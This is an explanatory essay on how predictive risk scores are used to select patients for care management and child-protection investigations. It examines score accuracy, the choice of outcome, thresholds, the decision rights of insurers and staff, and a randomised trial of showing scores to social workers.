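# Decision rights and accountability when predictive risk scores guide care management

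## Care management and the risk scores used in it

Care management is organised, continuing help for people with complex needs. A care manager, usually a nurse or social worker, assesses each person, makes a plan, coordinates the services they use and follows up. Insurers, clinics and social services run these programmes, and most have far fewer places than people who might use them. To choose among those people, many services use a risk score, a numerical estimate, based on recorded data, of how likely a person is to have a stated outcome, such as an emergency hospital admission, within a stated time.

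Services give these scores very different amounts of authority. A nurse in one clinic can ignore the score, while in another system it determines what a person gets and front-line staff may not change it. Who may act on a score, who may override it and who is accountable for the result are partly questions of management and law, but they are hard to discuss without knowing what the score measures.

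### The work and its limits

*Care Management*, a brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), divides the work into coordination, support for self-management and outreach. Daily tasks may include checking a patient's pills against the prescription list, phoning someone who came home from hospital the day before, or following up on a specialist appointment. Some clinics give parts of the job to pharmacists, dieticians or health coaches.

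Care managers find many problems that are not strictly medical. Community Care of North Carolina supports people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Its care managers interviewed 18,439 patients in 2016 and 2017. DuBard and Jackson report in *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* (2018) that 21% of these patients lacked transport, 23% had an unstable support system and 14% had unstable housing. Insurance claims contain little of this information, so a score built on them misses most of it.

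The same organisation had more than 1.6 million members and could give intensive care management to fewer than 1% of them at a time, because each care manager can take on only a small number of patients. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Wisconsin health system with two care management programmes. Each care manager had main responsibility for 20 to 25 patients in the more intensive programme and 75 in the lighter one, which involved about one contact a month.

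Patients with high risk scores often receive no extra help. Govier, Niederhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Hospital Readmissions and Association With Receipt of Post‐Hospitalization Care Coordination*, studied 326,988 high-risk US veterans who had left hospital. About one in ten received care coordination from the veterans' health service within a day. The researchers also say that little is known about how staff decide which of these veterans should get it.

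### From records to a phone call

The veterans' service, for example, uses a Care Assessment Need (CAN) score. A statistical model estimates a patient's chance of hospital admission or death from diagnoses, past use of care, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs. The service updates the result weekly, and staff see it as a number from 0 to 99.

The score is a percentile, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% risk. According to *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations*, a study of veterans facing surgery, a score of 80 corresponds to a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death within a year.

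The threshold is the score at which a rule calls for action. The model does not set this threshold. The surgery study counted scores of 80 and above as high risk, and Govier and colleagues counted scores of 85 and above, so a veteran with a score of 87 would be high-risk in both. Schuttner, Daniels and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Primary Care Planning Informatics Tool Informed by Data-Driven Multimorbidity Grouping*, would have excluded that veteran because they used a threshold of 90, which corresponds to roughly a 25% risk of admission.

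Schuttner and colleagues also followed what happened after patients' scores passed the threshold. In the veterans' service, a full-time primary care clinician has about 1,200 patients and works with a nurse care manager. The researchers built a tool that lists a team's high-scoring patients, groups them by illness and suggests steps such as a blood test or a vaccination. Six teams tried it in short meetings over several weeks. The tool displayed 351 patients. The teams reviewed 280 of them and planned 127 new actions for 91. When staff checked the charts about 60 days after the last meeting, patients had received 53 of those actions.

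About two-thirds of the patients the teams reviewed had a high score but got no new action from the meeting. That isn't necessarily a failure, since some may already have been getting all the care that would help them. But the teams clearly decide a good deal after they get the list, and the score accounts for only part of what they decide.

### How accurate is a score?

Suppose a model gives ten patients the following risks of going into hospital within a year, and three of them do.

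| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 60% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
| Went into hospital | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank people who will have the outcome above people who will not. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Here three patients went into hospital and seven did not, which makes 21 pairs with one patient from each group. The patient who went into hospital has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/21, or about 0.81. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

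Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies. The ten risks add up to 3.0 expected admissions, and three occurred, so on this rough check the model is well calibrated. Halving every prediction would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict 1.5 admissions instead of 3, and a rule to phone everyone at 40% or above would reach nobody. A high AUC therefore does not guarantee that a threshold makes sense.

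With the original numbers, a threshold of 40% selects patients 1, 2 and 3. Patient 2 is a false positive because the score is above the threshold but the patient did not have the outcome. Patient 6 is a false negative because the score is below the threshold but the patient was in hospital within the year. Lowering the threshold to 25% selects patient 6 but adds patients 4 and 5 as false positives. Which threshold is better depends on the harm of missing a patient, the resources wasted on an unnecessary call, and how many calls the staff can make. In care management, staff capacity is often the deciding factor.

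Real risk scores often make both errors. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* (Carroll, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared two models in an Illinois Medicaid organisation. Among members with more than a year of enrolment, 41% of those in the newer model's top 5% were among the top 5% of spenders, compared with 29% for the older model. Several of the researchers worked for the newer model's developer. Even with the newer model, 59% of the selected members were not top spenders and, because the two groups are the same size, the model also missed 59% of the true top spenders.

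If a care manager phones a patient flagged as high risk and the call prevents an admission, the patient later looks like a false positive. Carroll and colleagues left 11,446 people out of their main comparison because case management might have changed the spending that the models were meant to predict.

### Someone has already chosen the outcome

Choosing what a model predicts is a decision about whom the programme is for. The newer Illinois model predicts the total cost of a person's medical claims, while the Wisconsin score predicts admission or death within six months. Someone with frequent, expensive, planned treatment may rank high on the Illinois list and lower on the Wisconsin one, even if neither model is wrong.

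Cost is a convenient outcome to predict because insurers record it for everybody. But it measures the care people received, and people who struggle to get care may have low costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found serious racial bias of this kind in a widely used cost-based algorithm. California's Medicaid agency, the Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), made a different choice for its statewide tool. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, the tool identifies both people at high risk and members who are not using services they probably need.

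Nurses have also changed what the risk score measures. In *American Nurse*, Day, Lewis and colleagues describe a group of US health care providers whose staff thought the standard Medicare risk score, which predicts spending, was a poor guide to which patients to phone first. They replaced it with an "outreach score" that gives points for recent emergency visits, high-risk medicines, frailty and mental illness, and adjusts for conditions in the patient's county. The new score produced a very different call list for the same patients. The Medicare score classed 95.3% of them as low-risk, compared with 37.4% under the outreach score. This contrast is hard to interpret because the team applied the same cut-offs to two quite different scales, and staff chose the weights instead of fitting them to later outcomes.

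In child protection, the predicted outcome may be a child's removal from home. Agencies and courts decide whether to remove a child, so such a score partly predicts their decisions.

All these choices come before any care manager opens the list. A nurse can move individual patients up or down, but those changes cannot turn a list of expensive patients into a list of neglected ones.

### High risk and likely benefit

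Suppose outreach cuts patient A's risk of admission from 40% to 38% and patient B's from 20% to 12%. A list ranked by risk would put A first, although B benefits more from outreach. A programme with 100 places would prevent about two admissions if it enrolled patients like A, and about eight if it enrolled patients like B.

A risk score estimates the expected value of Y(0) given X, where Y(0) is a person's outcome without the programme and X is the person's recorded characteristics. If Y(1) is the person's outcome with the programme, the programme's effect is the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) given X. For admissions, a useful effect is negative, and its size is the benefit. Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

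*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials to test whether risk is a decent stand-in for benefit. The trials included a job training scheme, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. In most of them, higher-risk people gained more on average, but gains varied widely in ways that risk did not explain. Choosing people by estimated benefit did substantially better than choosing them by risk when the researchers simulated accurate estimates by giving the model part of the outcome data in advance. This was true even for a policymaker who cares most about the worst off. However, the data that most of the trials collected were not enough to produce accurate estimates. None of the trials tested care management, so they are evidence about the general logic of targeting by risk more than about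 any particular programme.

From 2009, Community Care of North Carolina gave patients points for high costs, chronic illnesses, many medicines and past hospital visits. It later added indicators of preventable hospital costs and of predicted admission. In August 2015 it began to rank people by "impactability", meaning how much money care management was expected to save.

DuBard and Jackson derived the Impactability Score from two regressions. The first related six months of spending to earlier illnesses, medicines and hospital use among 14,839 people who had not received care management. They then applied that equation to 23,455 people who had received it, to estimate what each would have spent without it. The difference between expected and actual spending was the estimated effect of care management. The second regression related that difference to the patients' earlier records, and its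 coefficients are used to calculate the score. A score of 200, the programme's threshold for outreach, means a predicted saving of $200 a month for six months. In May 2017 about 0.7% of 1.75 million members reached that threshold, roughly as many as the programme could serve.

Severe illness alone was not enough to pass the threshold. Only 11.3% of members with diabetes who were on dialysis passed it. Emergency visits, gaps in taking regular medicines, and spending that a person's illnesses did not explain mattered more than any diagnosis.

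DuBard and Jackson used each of several rules to pick 5,000 patients and estimated how much care management had saved per patient over six months. The estimated savings were $5,922 for patients with the highest Impactability Scores, $2,748 for those with the most emergency visits, $2,178 for those with the most inpatient stays, and $1,650 for those with the highest scores on a standard medical risk measure. Savings for a random sample of patients with a previous preventable hospital visit were $1,470, only $180 less than for the patients picked by the risk measure.

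The direction of this result is believable, but the reported gap is probably too large. Patients were not assigned at random, and both researchers worked for the organisation. They argue that any remaining selection bias should affect all the rules about equally, but they compared the rules on the same people whose savings had shaped the Impactability Score, which favours the rule based on that score. The score's target is savings within six months, and a patient whom a care manager connects with long-missing treatment may well cost more in that time.

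The Wisconsin study was a harder test because the health system applied a benefit score from an old programme to a new one. In the old programme, high-benefit patients had 117 fewer unplanned hospital events per 100 people over a year than matched patients outside it, while low-benefit patients showed no difference. In the new programme, patients with both high risk and high predicted benefit had 65 fewer events per 100, with a confidence interval from 1 to 128 and no clear saving. Among moderate-risk patients, the score did not identify any who benefited. Smith and colleagues conclude that a benefit score is specific to the programme and population it was developed in, and their results support this.

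Newer work is also promising but inconclusive. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) reports that a nationwide home blood pressure programme had an effect of 19 percentage points in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted benefit, against 5 points overall. The study could not rule out that differences between the groups account for part of the 19 points. For most services, then, a risk score narrows the list of patients to consider, and a care manager still has to judge who would respond to help.

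### What a score sets in motion

Insurers usually use a score to sort members into tiers. California's tool assigns each eligible Medicaid member to a low, medium-rising or high tier every month. Its purpose, according to DHCS's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025), is to find people who may benefit from outreach or care coordination. CountyCare, an Illinois Medicaid plan, offers care management to high-risk members and some moderate-risk ones, while low-risk members usually need no service. According to its *Care Management Program Description* (2025), CountyCare reserves the most intensive help for members with complex needs who show their willingness by completing a care plan, so a high tier alone is not enough to receive it.

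In primary care, risk scores are less strictly tied to particular actions. For *Implementing Risk Stratification in Primary Care*, Wagner, Hall and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at 15 US practices. When the score was easy to see, a high one could lead to faster attention, a referral to a care manager or automatically longer appointments. Staff did not use scores kept in a rarely opened part of the record. English "virtual wards", which began in Croydon in 2005, also used a predictive model to find people for joint health and social care at home. *Integrating care for high-risk patients in England using the virtual ward model* states that patients in such programmes should be both at high risk and likely to respond.

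The veterans' service has a firmer procedure for acting on its suicide-risk model. Every month the model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. A coordinator alerts the clinician, who re-evaluates the veteran's care, considers changes, contacts the veteran and documents the result. The clinician decides on treatment with the veteran. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* reports that clinicians completed the evaluation for 46% of identified patients in March 2017 and for 99% in September 2021.

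In child protection, a hotline worker who takes a report of suspected abuse or neglect may see a score while deciding whether to send an investigator. The family did not ask for the service and may lose a child, so evidence from these agencies is more useful for understanding how staff treat a score than for judging the harm a wrong score does in care management. In home care, a score or classification can determine the size of a support package. Australia's aged care tool turns an assessor's answers into a funding level that the assessor is not allowed to change.

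## Decision rights and the force given to a score

The Australian assessor and a nurse who is free to ignore a call list differ in their decision rights. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. The holder's decision takes effect even if it is a bad one. Within an organisation, these rights come from job descriptions, budgets, written rules and custom.

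Several people usually share one decision. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide it into four steps. Initiation is making a proposal, ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring the performance of those involved and rewarding or penalising them. In an outreach programme, an analyst might propose 40 patients, a lead nurse might approve 30 of them, outreach workers would call them, and a manager would check the results at the end of the quarter.

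Nurses exercise different decision rights when they refuse to ratify a proposal by removing a patient from the list generated by the risk score and when they initiate a proposal by adding one. Staff can have either right without the other, so a policy that merely lets clinicians "override the score" leaves unclear whether they may remove patients, add them, or both.

Expertise, access to a score and responsibility for patients do not amount to a decision right, though they are easily mistaken for one. Suppose Ana, a care manager with 20 years' experience, can see every patient's score and must look after the 60 patients on her caseload. If her supervisor picks those patients, Ana has no right to decide who they are. Discretion is the room for choice that a right leaves to its holder. A clerk who must enrol everybody with a score above 90 has the right to enrol people but no discretion over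 whom. Ana, by contrast, may have wide discretion over how often she phones each patient.

### Formal and real authority

Someone can also have the right to make a decision but little control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but both must spend effort to learn which option is best. A superior who has learned nothing approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because her own choice might well be worse.

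Suppose a supervisor learns enough to judge 20% of cases, and a nurse learns enough to judge 75%. The supervisor makes the real decision in 20% of cases. In another 60% (0.80 × 0.75), the supervisor is uninformed and approves the nurse's proposal. In the remaining 20%, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The supervisor has formal authority over every case, but the nurse has real authority over three times as many cases as the supervisor. Overload and urgency shift more real authority to the nurse because they leave the supervisor less time to look into each case.

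The model also gives a reason not to check everything. Let E be the chance that the supervisor is informed, e the chance that the nurse is, and b the value to the nurse of getting her preferred option. When the supervisor decides, the nurse can expect only a fraction β of b. The nurse's expected payoff is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e),

where g(e) is the cost of her effort. A small increase in e therefore brings her (1 − E)b for each unit. If the supervisor goes from judging 20% of cases herself to judging 80%, that return drops from 0.8b to 0.2b, and the nurse has much less reason to find out about her patients. This is a result about a simplified model, and real nurses have other reasons to learn about their patients, but the trade-off between control and initiative is plausible.

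A similar shift in authority can occur when a nurse uses a risk score. A nurse with formal authority over a list but only three minutes for each name will often know nothing about a patient that the score leaves out, so it is sensible to accept the list. Real authority has then moved to the people who chose the predicted outcome and the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because software has no interests and makes no effort, but the supplier or insurer behind it does have interests, which may differ from the nurse's.

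### How much force a score can have

The table lists six degrees of force that a score can be given. A score has no decision rights, so the column for proposals names the people who use it. The "list owner" is whoever has the right to send names to staff, such as an insurer or a central analytics team.

| Force of the score | Who proposes the action | Who can stop it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
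| Information | The care manager, who may use the score or ignore it | Whoever normally approves enrolment | Nothing happens |
| Recommendation | The list owner | The care manager, by not approving it | Nothing happens |
| Default | The list owner, through a rule tied to a threshold | The care manager, by opting the person out | The action goes ahead |
| Default with second sign-off | The list owner, through a rule tied to a threshold | The care manager, but only with a supervisor's approval | The action goes ahead |
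| Mandated review | The rule's authors propose a review; the reviewer proposes any change in care | Front-line staff cannot stop the review but can decide against a change | The review is overdue and care stays as it was |
| Binding score | The rule's authors | Nobody on the front line | The action goes ahead |

North Carolina's Medicaid programme used scores as information. Its indicators appeared in a web system and quarterly lists, and DuBard and Jackson write that these indicators informed local teams' outreach priorities.

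Partners Healthcare, a large Massachusetts health system, used its algorithm's list as a recommendation. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) describes how the algorithm picked out 7,651 of 63,629 Medicare patients in 2013, and how primary care practices then made the final choice. Clinicians judged 86.3% of the 2,685 patients in the analysis to be high-risk and referred 77.2% of those to care management, or about two-thirds of the patients they reviewed. A US federal primary care scheme also used two steps, an algorithm and then the care team's judgment.

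A recommendation and a default differ only when staff don't respond, in which case the default takes effect and the recommendation doesn't. This matters a lot when staff are busy. Suppose a list has 100 names, and staff get through 60 and reject 6 of those. Under a recommendation, 54 people get a call. Under a default, 94 do, including 40 whom nobody considered.

A risk score can have more force at some levels than at others. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes an algorithm that automatically identified patients for enrolment in a care programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles, enrolment depended on their doctor's input.

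Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires a second sign-off for some high-scoring child protection reports. The veterans' suicide-risk procedure is a mandated review, and Australia's aged care tool produces a binding score. A mandated review leaves the outcome open but can take more of a clinician's time than a default does, so the six degrees of force do not fall in a simple order.

A score can also have different force for people above and below the threshold. If staff may remove names from the list but not add them, the score is only a recommendation for people above the threshold but is binding for everyone below it, and those patients may never learn that the list exists.

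### Rights over the design

The most powerful rights over a score, such as the right to choose the outcome it predicts, are often the least visible to the people who use it. That choice mattered a great deal in the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, where Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Removing that disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

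Whoever has the right to set a threshold also partly determines staff workloads. A Medicare programme for Black and Hispanic members with diabetes or high blood pressure used a cut-off of 78% on its risk scale. According to *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues*, the choice reflected members' risk, the potential benefit and the care managers' capacity. In its older programme, the Wisconsin health system classed patients as high-risk above a predicted risk of 13%, and from 2017 it also looked for patients with a predicted saving above $1,200. Smith and colleagues report that for its newer programme the system decided to find 80% of patients through the scores and 20% through referrals from primary care, which fixed in advance how much doctors could shape the caseload.

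Someone must also have the right to change the model. North Carolina's programme changed its indicators in 2011 and again in 2013. Each change altered the lists that local teams used, so the teams were choosing among different people even though their right to choose had not changed.

Staff need some access to a score's design to use any of these rights well. UnitedHealthcare, a large US insurer, used past spending and its own risk score to find Medicaid members eligible for its complex case management programme in 15 states. *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid* notes that the university researchers who studied those members could not see the components of the score. A clinic that could not see them either could say that a score looked wrong for a patient, but would struggle to explain why or propose a better one.

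The right to suspend a score is easy to overlook until something breaks. If a data feed fails and recent hospital stays are missing from the records, a nurse can correct the cases she recognises, but only someone with the right to suspend the score can stop the faulty list from going out. That person also needs a substitute ready, such as last month's list or referrals alone, because otherwise suspending the score also stops the outreach.

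### One insurer and its practices

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a non-profit insurer, divided these decision rights in several ways. In October 2014 it launched the High Intensity Care Model, a home-based programme for older and disabled members with complex illness. Six physician organisations, which represent groups of practices, took part at first, and the programme enrolled about 1,500 patients.

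The insurer held the right to design the list. MICMT's *High Intensity Care Model Self Study* (2020), a training module from the institute that supports the insurer's care management work, explains how the insurer did so. It counted how many of 35 chronic conditions appeared at least twice in a member's claims over two years, then added indicators such as recent hospital stays, repeat emergency visits, the number of different medicines and self-rated health. It used data from 2012 and 2013 to choose the cut-points that best predicted 2014 costs. Members with more conditions or indicators got priority.

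The physician organisations received the finished list and passed it to practices, whose staff contacted the patients. A nurse or social worker obtained each patient's consent during a home visit and drew up a plan, which a team discussed at a weekly meeting. The team could also discharge patients, for example after three missed visits. Practices therefore had considerable decision rights over care but very few over eligibility.

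For *Socially situated risk*, Nong and Adler-Milstein (2021) interviewed 19 administrators from the six physician organisations and seven others. Administrators said that claims data arrived quarterly and were often out of date, and that staff spent time checking and editing the lists. One described phoning a supposedly high-need patient who was on a golf course. Another recalled that, when the programme began, physicians could not nominate patients who were not on the list. The interviews also covered other payers' programmes, so not every complaint concerns this one.

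Some organisations built their own scores from hospital admission and discharge notices, which are more current than claims. But many could not get the payer to use those scores, so they relied on clinicians' input as a workaround. One administrator said most programmes had added a second step in which a clinician could move a patient from low to high risk, for instance after the death of a spouse. The Michigan training module contains a teaching case in which hospital staff refer an 80-year-old woman and her doctor agrees, so by 2020 patients seem to have been able to enter care management by referral as well as from the list.

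The practice has a different right over the insurer's own care managers. It can end their involvement with a patient it already manages, but only if it responds to them. *Commercial Care Management Programs & Collaboration with Provider Delivered Care Management (PDCM)* (Gebstadt and Lebioda, 2024) explains that when the insurer's analytics flag such a patient, the insurer's nurse phones the practice first. If the practice says it has the patient's needs covered, the insurer closes its case, but if the practice does not call back, the case stays open.

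Blue Care Network, an affiliated insurer, gave practices more discretion in 2023. Its *BCN and BCN Advantage PDCM Frequently Asked Question* (2023) says that practices could bill for care management and decide who was qualified to join the care team. The first monthly patient lists were to contain only demographic and provider details. Without claims history or a score, practices would have had to work out for themselves which eligible patients needed help.

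### Should rights follow knowledge?

The Michigan administrators' complaint was that the insurer decided who was eligible while doctors knew who needed help. Jensen and Meckling supply the general argument behind it. Applied to care management, it runs as follows:

1. People choose patients better when they know the facts that bear on the choice.
2. Some of those facts are costly to pass on to somebody else.
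3. An organisation can bring knowledge and decision rights together by moving the knowledge to the person with the right, or by moving the right to the person with the knowledge.
4. It should move whichever is cheaper to move.
5. The facts that show who would respond to care management are mostly local and costly to pass on.
6. Local staff should therefore have the right to choose patients.

Jensen and Meckling call knowledge "specific" when it is hard to transfer and "general" when it is easy, where transfer means that the recipient understands the information well enough to act on it. They also explain why specific knowledge is harder to transfer than it looks in hindsight. Before a patient has a crisis, nobody knows which fact will matter, so a nurse would have to report every change in every patient's household to be sure of including the important one, such as a daughter moving away.

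The fifth premise is the weak one. Nong and Adler-Milstein show that administrators believed doctors knew better than the algorithms, but the study did not compare the outcomes of the doctors' choices with those of the algorithms' choices. Some relevant knowledge also isn't local. No nurse can remember what happened to thousands of people with similar records, but statistical analysis can produce that knowledge, and a score is an easy way to deliver it to a clinic. The argument therefore supports local rights over decisions about individual patients' care much better than local rights over the model.

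Technology can also change who should hold a decision right. Jensen and Meckling expect decisions to become more centralised when local knowledge becomes easier to send upwards, and less centralised when central knowledge becomes easier to send down. Daily hospital notices give an insurer some information that only the practice used to have, and a readable score gives the practice some that only the insurer had.

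Even where local staff have the best information, their aims may differ from the programme's. Jensen and Meckling acknowledge that moving a decision right down the organisation reduces the losses from poor information but increases those from conflicting aims. Suppose that when head office chooses patients, poor information wastes 100 places a year and conflicting aims waste none. With a regional team the figures are 60 and 10, and with individual practices they are 30 and 55. The regional team should choose, even though the practices know more, because it wastes 70 places in total, compared with 85 for the practices and 100 for head office.

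In Michigan, both practices and insurers had incentives of this kind. Blue Care Network paid practices a fee for each care management service and did not yet tie it to performance or outcome measures. At Blue Cross, extra support for a practice's patient counted towards the insurer's target for members managed. Either arrangement could encourage staff to enrol people who would gain little, though there is no evidence here that it did. Fama and Jensen's solution is to separate decision rights so that the person who proposes and carries out a decision is not the only one who approves and checks it.

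Local choice can also mean that similar patients get different treatment. After adjusting for patient and doctor characteristics, *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* found that the share of listed patients classed as high-risk ranged from 36% to 99% across 35 practices. The share referred ranged from 18% to 96%. These ranges exclude more than 40 practices that gave the same answer for all their listed patients. Some of the variation may be reasonable, since practices had different staff and services, but patients' needs alone are unlikely to explain ranges this wide. A uniform score doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, as the racial bias in the cost-based algorithm showed.

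If every practice can add whoever it thinks needs help, the total may exceed the places available, and professional judgment will not necessarily prevent this. In Massachusetts, practices that lacked the capacity to manage all their patients classed 93.5% of those on their lists as high-risk. Jensen and Meckling treat budgets as a way to divide decision rights, with head office fixing the amount and local managers using what they know to spend it. Wisconsin's 20% share for referrals divides decision rights in roughly this way. A rule that forbids all additions also protects the budget, but it prevents good additions as well as bad ones.

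Local staff should still be able to use their knowledge to choose individual patients, including some whom the score misses. Given these objections, however, the number of places should be fixed, and someone else should check the pattern of their choices.

### A table of rights for one programme

A fictional county service phones older people at high risk of an unplanned hospital admission. Its four care managers can each support 60 people, and about 20 of the 240 places open each month. The service keeps 16 of those for people whose risk score is above a threshold and 4 for people whom staff refer. The score works as a default, so a person above the threshold gets a call unless a care manager opts them out.

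| Decision | Proposes | Approves or can stop | Carries out | Checks | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the predicted outcome | Analyst and lead nurse | Programme board | Analyst | Outside reviewer, yearly | The old outcome stays |
| Set the threshold and the number of referral places | Programme manager | Service director | Analyst | Programme board, quarterly | Both stay as they are |
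| Change the model | Analyst | Programme board | Analyst | Outside reviewer, before use | The old version stays in use |
| Suspend the score | Any member of staff | Programme manager or lead nurse, acting alone | Analyst, the same day | Programme board, within two weeks | The score stays in use |
| Phone a person above the threshold | Programme manager, through the monthly list | Care manager can opt the person out | Outreach worker | Lead nurse, from a monthly sample | The call goes ahead after ten working days |
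| Phone a person below the threshold | Care manager or family doctor | Lead nurse, within the four places | Outreach worker | Programme manager, monthly | The call goes ahead after five working days if a place is free |
| Enrol a person after the call | Care manager | The person, who may refuse | Care manager | Lead nurse, from a monthly sample | The person is not enrolled |
| End support | Care manager or the person | Lead nurse can stop a care manager's proposal, but not the person's choice to leave | Care manager | Programme manager, quarterly | Support continues |

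Suppose an 81-year-old man scores just below the threshold, and his care manager hears that his wife has died and proposes a call. The lead nurse is on leave and does not reply, so the call goes ahead after five working days if one of the four places is free. If the service treated silence as a refusal, a busy or absent lead nurse would block the call without making a decision.

If staff propose six such people in a month, two have to wait. The care manager cannot lower the threshold or take a place from the main list for them. She can ask the programme manager to propose more referral places, and the service director then decides whether to take those places from people with higher scores.

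## How a score changes what care staff decide

Decision rights determine who may act on a risk score, but two people with the same right can respond to it differently. A score can change which patients staff select, how staff reason about them, and what happens to them afterwards, and any of these can change without the others. Suppose a nurse chooses 20 of 100 patients for a programme, then sees their scores and replaces five. If the programme reduces the risk of admission by 10 percentage points more for each new patient than for the one replaced, the changes prevent half an admission on average. Nobody would notice that effect in the hospital's figures, even though a quarter of the list changed. The nurse might instead keep the same 20 patients but ask them better questions.

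Services also tend to introduce a score alongside other changes, such as a duty to review high-scoring patients, a payment for doing so, or staff to phone them. A trial can isolate the score's effect only if it gives the score to some staff and not others and keeps everything else the same.

### A trial that varied only the score

The trial closest to this took place in child protection. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, worked with one of the largest counties in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigated about 30%.

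The county's tool estimated a child's chance of removal to foster care within two years and showed it as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model had an AUC of 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could look up themselves. It did not use the new allegation, which the team read aloud before anyone opened the tool. The workers' training had made clear that they had important information the score lacked.

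The researchers randomised 4,681 children by household. The tool displayed the score for one group and nothing for the other. A family that was reported again stayed in its group. Nobody had to open the tool or follow the score. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and may have looked at it in others without writing it down.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the teams did not see. They counted six kinds of visit for each child: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and confirmed maltreatment. They standardised each count by subtracting the control group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged the six and standardised the result. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself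 send a child to a doctor.

Children whose teams could see the score had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than children whose teams could not (p = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer injury admissions (0.034 fewer per child, from a base of 0.166), and the share in the worst 1% of the harm index was 60% lower. Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others, a gap about nine times the average effect of the score.

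This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The result for the index is barely significant at the usual threshold, and the fall in injuries narrowly misses it (p = 0.068). The researchers registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the outcomes gave similar results, the weakest being a 13% fall in separate harm-related visits (p = 0.100). New reports and removals did not clearly change, but the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

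Because of a technical fault, workers tried to see a score but could not for 11% of the children in the score group. Those children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing scores.

### Different children, but not higher scores

The teams did not investigate more children overall when they had the score. More surprisingly, they investigated roughly the same share of children at each score level, including the high ones, whether or not they could see the score. The improvement came from choosing different children for reasons the score did not capture.

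Randomisation can show that the choices improved. Suppose two teams are each given 100 children, 10 of whom will be badly hurt unless somebody steps in, and each team investigates 30. If one team finds four of the ten and the other finds seven, six children will be hurt among the 70 the first team did not visit, and three among the second team's 70. Because the groups start out alike, less harm among the unvisited children means the team was better at telling who was safe. In Colorado, the unvisited children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, although this result was only marginally significant. With the score, investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

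Two common worries about scores are automation bias and algorithm aversion. Grimon and Mills found neither pattern among the Colorado teams and conclude that neither explains their results. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it against other information. If the teams had simply followed the score, they would have investigated more high-scoring children and fewer low-scoring ones. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount an algorithm's output even when using it would improve the decision. If the teams had been averse to the score, they would have ignored it or shifted investigations away from high-scoring children, and the children would have been unlikely to benefit.

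An average can hide opposite changes by different supervisors, however. Suppose two supervisors handle equal numbers of high-scoring children, and each investigates three in ten without seeing the scores. When they see the scores, one investigates six in ten and the other investigates none. The first may be deferring too much and the second too little, but the overall rate is still three in ten. The trial also provides little evidence about how workers respond to a wrong score. An episode of faulty scores in Allegheny County is a better test of that.

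How often staff agree with a risk score is not enough to show automation bias or algorithm aversion. A nurse who accepts a score shows automation bias if she has a discharge letter that contradicts it, but not if she knows nothing else about the patient. A nurse who ignores a high score because the patient moved into a nursing home last week is not showing algorithm aversion.

### What the teams discussed

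The teams took notes during their meetings, so the researchers could also look for changes in how workers reasoned. They used a computer to sort the notes from about 11,000 reports into 131 topics, then tested how well a note's topics predicted whether the team had seen a score. The AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing, so the discussions did change, but only slightly.

The topics were hard to interpret, so the researchers counted groups of words instead. With the score, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. That is plausible, but word counts are weak evidence for it, because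 a worker who has just read out a score built from a family's past may write "prior" more often without thinking any differently.

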